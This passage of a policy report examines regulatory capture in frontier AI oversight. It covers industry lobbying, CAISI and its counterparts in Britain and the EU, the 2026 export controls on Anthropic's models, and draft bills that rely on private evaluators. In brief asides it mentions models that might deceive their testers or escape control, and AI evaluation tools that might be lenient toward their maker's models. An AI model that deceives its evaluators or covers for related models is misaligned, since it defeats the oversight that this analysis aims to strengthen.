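Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, but weaker evidence against Wagner's version, because she was concerned about sheer volume and the main comparison holds the length of comments constant. The researchers also set aside extra attachments, which an official might still have to read. And a developer's most valuable knowledge is often unpublished. If a developer told an agency about a test that nobody else could run, its comment might contain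 no citations and still be the one that officials relied on.

It's also unclear how much comments affect rules. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the AI comments changed anything, because many of the proposals haven't led to a rule. In other fields, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

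Comments also leave out what companies say in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. If an AGI authority published every comment but kept no record of its meetings, outsiders would see only the less revealing evidence.

### Safety as an argument against oversight

Developers' safety work can serve the public and still help them avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives an example from Google's 2021 response to the draft AI Act. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods that train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. These technologies might give users more privacy, but Google said they would also make it difficult to give regulators direct access to the data.

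Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in the way companies talk about safety tests. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 both described the science of testing AI models as "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason against passing overly prescriptive laws too early. Yet both used such tests to decide what safeguards their own models needed. Yew and Judge argue that the companies present the tests as rigorous enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to justify law.

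The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can revise its own policy within weeks if a test turns out to be useless, whereas a legislature might take years. In its letter, Anthropic also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures fail to protect people, and their documents can't show whether a company believed its argument or merely found it convenient. If a developer kept calling the tests immature as they improved, that would be stronger evidence that the argument was merely convenient.

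These studies come closer to linking a request with a result in the case of open-source software. Google asked for the AI Act to exempt such software, and the final law did so with some exceptions. But others may have wanted the same exemption for their own reasons.

Safety concerns may also have changed the law's focus. *AI Safety* (2024), an essay by Deepak P, compares versions of the AI Act and argues that the wording moved from the safety of people towards the safety of AI systems, at the expense of less visible harms. But much more capable chatbots appeared between the 2021 draft and the debates of December 2023, so legislators had an obvious reason to rewrite the Act.

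Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries about nearly the opposite, that powerful organisations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites him for the point that rapid innovation adds to the risk of capture, on top of the knowledge gap and the concentration of resources. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about capture. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the bans because they were good for business.

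Metcalf's argument and R Street's comparison identify a motive and an opportunity, but they don't measure how often companies have used safety rules in this way. Events since 2024 fit the fear of weak rules better. But the same developer could want both outcomes at different times. It gains by arguing for delay while it can still prevent a law, and by having its existing practices written into the text once a law looks certain, so that only its competitors have to change. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, described large companies' motives in much the same way.

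### Who pays for policy research

An AGI authority that distrusted developers would probably turn to universities and non-profit groups, but developers fund some of these too. Yew and Judge report that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to independent researchers, and that Meta has funded university staff to develop tests of language models.

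Private donations could create a less visible dependence. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, considers what would happen if the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff became the main source of funding for groups meant to oversee the company. A group that hoped for a grant might choose a different target for its next critical report without being told to. The post offers no evidence that any group has done this.

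Paid expertise has reached regulators in other industries. Yew and Judge report that after the 2007 financial crash, a trade association for securities firms paid professors at elite universities to comment on proposed reforms, and most of the comments opposed the reforms. Hemmerich and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest. Researchers could run the same check on comments about AI policy by tracing who funded each cited study. Officials would then know to look for a second study when the first had a link to industry, although that link wouldn't make the first one wrong.

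### The case for listening to industry

Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a field as technical as AI. A rule written without it might require a test that doesn't work, or miss a danger that only developers had seen. One interviewee said that adding technical staff to congressional offices made the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. This could reflect industry influence, particularly if companies fund the posts, but the staff might have spotted bad ideas.

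In McCarty's model, a regulator is also better off taking a biased firm's advice than guessing. In practice, such advice often mixes useful information with self-serving claims. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave legislators both real help and claims that suited the company.

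However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce AI's harms often lies outside the companies that develop the models. For example, a hospital may know better than a developer how its doctors would misuse a diagnostic tool. This argument is strongest for harms that depend on how people use AI. It is weaker for judging whether an unreleased model could deceive its testers, the kind of question an AGI authority would most often face.

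An authority could use developers' knowledge and still make their influence easier to trace. Before drafting a rule, it could write down what it planned to require, then log every request developers made in meetings or in writing, and publish both with the final text. Researchers could then check whether its rules changed in developers' favour more often than in favour of others with equally good evidence. The log would miss any influence on the first plan, so the authority would need to consult people outside the industry before writing it. Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that this early stage may be the most important time to involve them.

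## Staffing and independence of existing government AI bodies

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most capable AI models. None is an AGI regulator, and only the European one can give developers binding orders. They are too new to show how such an agency changes over decades, but all three have had to hire experts and seek access to models. The American one did so in 2026 while its government was in a dispute with a leading developer.

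### Size, pay and powers

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name is still common. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the government's technology department. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

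| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125 in total |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | About $80 million | No separate figure |
| Technical pay | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Up to about £145,000 | EU staff pay scales |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines |
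| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can require access |

The British and European staffing and pay figures are from 2025. The AI Office's total headcount overstates its capacity for testing, because many of its staff write guidance or promote the use of AI.

None of the three bodies appears to publish how many of its staff came from frontier developers, or how many later joined one, but people have moved in both directions. CAISI's staff have included Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, and the British institute made Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the American body's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then the British institute, then OpenAI. These cases can't show how common such moves are, or whether anyone made a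 decision to please a future employer.

CAISI's budget is small even for 30 people. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, 30 would cost $10.5 million, more than Congress gave CAISI for the year. A loan from a government technology fund raised the 2026 total to about $15 million. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, but IFP thinks CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

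More money would buy more staff, but it wouldn't make CAISI self-sufficient. IFP's formula implies that a CAISI with an $84 million budget would spend only about $6 million on computing power. It could run more tests, but it would still be testing models that developers had trained and agreed to share. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, so CAISI would also still be small compared with the companies.

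The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and order the developer to withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of these powers were due to begin in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the office will use them against an unwilling company.

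### Testing by consent

CAISI can't compel developers to give it access to a model, so it has to remain a partner they want. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how CAISI and the British institute found security faults in the two companies' systems. NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the repairs. The work probably made the models safer, but the public learned about the faults mainly from the companies that had them, and a developer could end such an arrangement if it disliked the results.

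CAISI expanded its testing agreements with developers in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a new voluntary framework under which companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that an earlier draft allowed for 90 days.

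CAISI's mandate is also friendly to industry. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's primary point of contact in the government and lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Because elected leaders asked CAISI to help developers as part of its job, that help isn't evidence of capture. But an AGI authority with the same mandate would have trouble showing that it cleared a model for the public's benefit rather than the developer's.

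Companies could gain more influence if they helped to pay for CAISI's work. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit foundation through which industry and charities could fund fellowships and partnerships at NIST. This money might bring in experts that CAISI can't otherwise afford, but it might also make CAISI hesitant to offend donors. Congress could reduce that risk by barring gifts from any developer whose models CAISI tests. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The company might want better testing, or it might prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with binding powers.

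### A director who left within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. The administration was then in open conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Burns was gone within days. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him resign after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, in which an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. On this account, the department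 chose Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still being hired.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. But the department didn't say why it changed its mind, so it didn't contradict the Post's explanation, which came from unnamed sources.

A government could reasonably bar a developer's recent employees from judging that developer's models, as long as it applied the same rule to every developer. The reported objection to Burns was different because it concerned one company, with which the administration had a dispute, and neither account mentions any objection to his time at OpenAI. If a government excluded people from one developer but accepted them from its rivals, its experts would know some companies much better than others and might sympathise more with the companies they knew.

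The episode may also discourage other candidates. An expert who leaves a well-paid job for the government takes the risk that her old employer will fall out of favour. That risk would shrink an already small pool of recruits, especially among people from companies that argue with the government.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the report in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) and asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned the public about weaknesses in Chinese models.

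Budd relied on the newspaper, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the instruction, but later evidence supports it. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI's results were no longer appearing. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The halt doesn't seem to have been total. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. In July, CAISI and the British institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and Khanna quoted their finding that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both known exceptions involve foreign competitors, but this doesn't prove a policy of protecting American firms, since CAISI's best-known earlier reports were also about a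 Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. The June order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, the Journal reported. An authority could protect dangerous details and still publish which model it tested, when, and whether the model passed. Without that information, outsiders can't compare the government's decisions with its evidence, and those decisions became more consequential within days.

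### The export controls on Anthropic

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because of concerns about their offensive cyber abilities, and the company took the models offline. CAISI had no power to impose similar controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the Commerce Department's controls as in effect a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers.

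The decision came after Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon's motives are unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so a ban would cost it money, but it also develops its own models. Anthropic publicly dismissed the concerns.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which was decided by a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personal relations also mattered. A White House official blamed Anthropic's inability to communicate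 and said the government's hands were tied. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

Officials then held technical meetings in Washington, and the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic's security plans satisfied him, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news report. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, reported Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear why the models had to go offline if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, and the company's summary left out any doubts CAISI had about them. A published test report could have settled the matter, but the public had only the account of Anthropic, which wanted its models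 back online.

The controls may still have been justified. A model that can attack computer systems is dangerous, and two weeks is a modest delay if the safeguards improved. But the same events would also fit a government punishing a company it disliked. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would not settle which explanation is right, because it is about whether an industry shifted policy towards its own interests. Here the government acted against one firm after a complaint from another, then relented after talks that nobody outside could follow.

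### The rest of 2026

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* reported that it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. On 20 July the department confirmed that Chris Fall, CAISI's director, was resigning. Axios' *Scoop* reported that an official said his appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Fall's departure meant that CAISI had lost two directors in three months, but no one had given a public reason for it, so it isn't good evidence of political pressure.

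In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check it. He also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which develops AI. Zuckerberg may therefore have had more say over the government's view of the risks than the staff who test the models.

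Control of CAISI also moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

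Critics of the arrangement fear that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some force after June, because tests don't protect anyone if nobody in power reads the results. But the arrangement is informal and depends on who holds a few jobs. On 19 November, news broke that Cairncross was leaving. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reported conflicting accounts of whether he had resigned or the White House had fired him. CAISI still had no permanent director that month.

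### Dependence and favouritism

Dependence on developers and favouritism by politicians are separate problems. Whoever is president, CAISI needs developers' consent to test their models and recruits from a field in which they employ many of the experts. Political leaders could favour or punish a company even if CAISI had ample expert staff and a legal right to test every model.

The evidence for favouritism in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that CAISI's dependence on developers changed a result. Nobody has shown that CAISI softened a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, but Burns was reportedly removed because of a connection to a particular company. In June, people with access to the president had more influence than the people who ran the tests. A company that wanted to influence the outcome would have gained little by winning over CAISI's examiners, and Amazon went to a cabinet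 member instead. The lack of evidence that CAISI softened its findings may partly be because it could decide so little.

Each problem also needs its own remedy. A legal right to test models, like the EU's, would let an authority publish a bad result without losing access, but it wouldn't stop a minister from ordering the authority to ignore the result. A law could make favouritism harder by requiring the same hiring rules for people from every developer, and a published reason whenever the government restricts a model or lifts a restriction. The reason would have to refer to the test results, so that readers could check whether companies with similar results had been treated the same way.

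The problems can also make each other worse. If political disputes drive experts away, an authority has to rely more on what developers tell it. And if it publishes nothing, developers can describe its findings as they like.

### Whether AI tools could replace scarce experts

An authority that can't hire enough experts might use AI models to do some of their work. Much of an evaluation is laborious rather than difficult. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. A capable AI model could read those pages in minutes and mark passages for a person to check.

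Judging the quality of a safety plan would be harder to hand over to a tool, because there is often no agreed answer to check the tool against. The authority could give the tool pairs of plans that experts had already compared, and count how often it chose the same plan as the experts. But a modest score would mean little. Suppose, with invented numbers, a tool agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs. A tool that guessed at random would do at least that well about one time in 35. If the authority tried ten tools that were all guessing, the chance that at least one would score 60 or more would be about one in four.

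Even if the tool's score reflected real skill, an official who followed its advice would pick the plan that experts thought worse 40 times in 100. The experts could also be wrong, so the tool's choice might occasionally be the better one. Its advice on whether a model is safe to release would be even harder to check, because a new authority would have few past decisions with known outcomes.

The best tools would also come from the companies that the authority regulates. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. The NSA was reportedly using it in April, but the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have it weeks after its release, according to IFP. A regulator that depended on such a model would need the developer's permission to do its job. It could also lose access because of its own government's decisions, as might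 have happened in June to anyone who relied on Fable.

A developer that hosted the tool might be able to see the authority's questions and work out what it planned to test. KPMG used stolen lists to get similar information about its inspectors' plans. The tool might also be lenient with its maker's other models, even unintentionally, because models with similar training could have the same blind spots.

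An authority could avoid some of this by running the tool on its own computers. It could do so today with open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the strongest of these come from Chinese companies, and CAISI has reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. A law could instead require each frontier developer to supply a fixed copy of its best model for the authority to run privately.

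The authority would then have to check the tool for bias. Suppose officials hid 50 known faults in the test records of each developer's models. If the tool found 45 of the faults in each rival's records but only 30 in its own maker's, officials would know not to rely on it for its maker's models. The faults would still have to be chosen by people who understand the models well enough to recognize a serious one.

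## Draft laws and private evaluators for frontier AI

CAISI lacks the staff and legal power to check every frontier model, so the main American plans of 2026 would give much of the work to private experts. A private body can pay more than a government agency, but it still needs money and access to models, and developers are the most likely source of both.

### An industry-funded standards body

The best-known plan came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that the brokerage industry funds and helps to run. It writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision.

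Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top experts and a lot of computing power. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but doesn't say how many seats the developers would hold.

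The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which a new body would report to the SEC. People familiar with the plan said AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would fund the body. The plan was still under consideration in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

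During Hassabis's voluntary phase, the body couldn't stop a release. He gives no date for the change to compulsory testing and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready. A developer that wanted to put off the change could keep calling the tests immature, an argument Anthropic made in 2024 against early, prescriptive laws. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for a voluntary phase but wanted a precise timetable for ending it.

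Developers would also help write the first tests, and the body would develop secret ones later. Until then, a developer could prepare its model for the known tests, much as KPMG prepared its files for inspectors.

### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). If all 22 vote and the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to pass a measure and one to block it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest, so that a board comes to favor industry without any change in the number of seats.

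Thomas, who favours an AI version of FINRA, would require each independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, because he wants governors whom the industry respects. But on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate, so a persistent critic of the developers would have little chance of a seat.

FINRA's critics say it is too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considered its fines too low. Bennett said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. SLCG, an economics consultancy, found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, although by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms on investor disputes. These complaints also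 don't establish that brokers caused the leniency.

In March 2026 an investor advocate told a House hearing that FINRA's revision of its rulebook was a way to appease the industry, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but with closer supervision by the SEC. Members of Congress have also objected that FINRA doesn't have to follow federal freedom of information law, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*. An AI body could keep its dealings with developers just as private unless the law required it to publish them.

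Self-regulation in finance has needed a strong government supervisor. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's powers over self-regulatory organizations in 1975 because experience had exposed gaps in their work. The SEC could then change the organizations' rules and enforce the law directly. But Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the expertise to judge whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It would depend on the standards body to explain the tests, and the standards body would depend on the developers, so adding a supervisor wouldn't close the knowledge gap.

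### Pay, access and the case for a private body

Thomas's best argument for a private body is that a self-regulatory organization could pay the going rate for good AI engineers. He puts that rate at about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by law. This would give any single developer less financial leverage than a direct contribution would.

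However, a body can pay industry salaries without having governors from the industry. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, can match private pay, and no more than two of its five board members may be accountants. An AI body could copy that arrangement and fund itself from Thomas's levy. It would lose the speed Thomas expects when an industry writes its own rules, but its staff could still ask developers for advice.

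Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but are more worried about its funding and its access to models. Evaluators currently see what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

Under one proposal, agreements would tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either. Industry money would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of it would go to the people who define what counts as safe. Separate institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the tests. To deal with the shortage of talent, the proposal includes stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships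 in return for service, so that evaluation doesn't become a step towards a job at a developer.

This division would protect the standards from capture better than it would protect the testing. RAND's staff would still need developers to explain unfamiliar models, and a developer could offer them jobs. The arrangement would also be harder to run than a single body, because three organisations would have to agree on what each test was for.

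Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, would allow a self-regulatory organization only a limited role and would not let it replace a broader framework of public rules. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives more weight to the case for self-regulation in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He considers the government's lack of expertise a serious reason to delegate power to private experts, but notes that self-regulation has failed in recurring ways.

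The financial reform group Better Markets (2026) raised a different risk, insider trading, in its comments on the voluntary government review that President Trump ordered in June. Anyone who sees a model 30 days early learns something that could move share prices. A reviewer could buy shares in a developer's business partners before a strong model came out, or sell them before a failed review became public. Better Markets wants trading restrictions on everyone with access. A private body would need the same restrictions, because a reviewer who owned shares that would gain from a release would have a reason to approve it.

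### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, the government would keep the power to stop a model but would rely on private assessors for much of the evidence.

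Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license independent verification organizations, or verifiers. The Under Secretary would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The strictest rules would cover developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess its safety practices and report at least every six months.

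The verifier would have a legal right to see the developer's unredacted records and systems and to talk to its staff. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before the government sees it, although the verifier and developer could still discuss a draft.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, but the bill leaves the Under Secretary to define independence. A strict definition might exclude most of the people who can do the work, while a loose one might admit a firm whose staff all hoped to join a developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report each year on the number of verifiers, their independence and any threats to it. The GAO works for Congress, so it could expose a definition that was too loose but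 only recommend changing it.

The bill requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't repeat these limits for verifiers. It requires only that the developer "retain" one, which presumably means paying it, and leaves the details to the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest.

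The developer would mostly control publication. It would post a summary and a redacted copy of each report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed excessive. The verifier would have no right to publish its own version, and the public couldn't request the report under freedom of information law.

A developer could also reject a verifier's advice. It would have to describe its planned response, and the verifier would have to say whether the plan was adequate. But the bill sets no penalty for an inadequate response. The Under Secretary might be able to require repairs through regulations, so a lot would depend on who held the post.

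An Under Secretary who favoured the industry could also exempt some developers from the law. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine whom it covers, but not lower them. A stricter successor therefore couldn't bring those developers back under the law, even if cheaper training methods had made smaller models dangerous.

### One official with the power to stop a model

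Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

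The bill would prevent some of what happened in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after a complaint to the Treasury. It would bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish the reasons for a final order, and a court could overturn one that was arbitrary or unlawful.

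These protections are weaker for provisional orders. The Secretary would have to explain a provisional order to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to publish it, and courts generally couldn't review it until a final order followed. A future Secretary could impose a restriction lasting two weeks, as June's controls did, without ever explaining it to the public.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but nobody could compel the Secretary to act on the report. A developer that wanted to keep a dangerous model on the market would therefore need to persuade only one official. The bill could reduce the risk of capture by requiring the Secretary to give Congress a written reason for not acting.

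### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also relies on private evaluators but gives the government less control over them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

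Registration is much weaker than licensing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving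 the model on the market.

| | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for evaluation | Mostly industry | Presumably the developer | The developer may pay |
| Who evaluates | The body, with government laboratories | A verifier the developer retains | A registered private evaluator |
| Check on the evaluator | Federal oversight | Licence and yearly GAO reports | Self-certification |
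| Who can stop a model | The body, once testing is compulsory | The commerce secretary | A federal court |

Some of the criticism understates the case for using a court. A federal judge is harder to lobby than a cabinet member and has less reason to punish a company that has quarrelled with the president. After the events of June, Anthropic had good grounds to want that protection. Hashim himself explains the draft as a company protecting itself from a capricious government.

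But the court would also make the knowledge gap matter more. The department would have to prove its case to a judge who probably knew less about AI than its own staff did, while the developer would have much of the evidence and many of the best expert witnesses. In an uncertain case, the model would stay on the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary can act first, and the developer has to wait for a court.

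The events of June can't fully explain Anthropic's choice. In July, after the government had lifted the controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The October draft gave no agency that power. The draft may have been a compromise to win votes, or Anthropic may have changed its mind.

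Anthropic's public defence was limited. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. However, the draft's weakest provisions were those that would limit a developer's influence over its evaluator.

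### State audit laws

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, would require developers to satisfy a state government as well as the federal one. Hashim says both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override it, along with the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Obernolte and Trahan want a single national standard. There are so few qualified assessors that fifty different audit regimes could all end up short of staff.

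The disadvantage is that a captured federal regulator would have no competitor. After the second 737 MAX crash, foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. A state that ran its own audits could similarly expose a weak federal assessment, even if the state couldn't block a model.

The FRONTIER Act keeps a smaller role for the states. A state attorney general could receive the verifiers' reports and sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This would help if federal officials ignored a violation, but not if their rules were too lenient. Anthropic's draft would restrict states more than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by stopping state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

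### When the assessed firm pays its assessor

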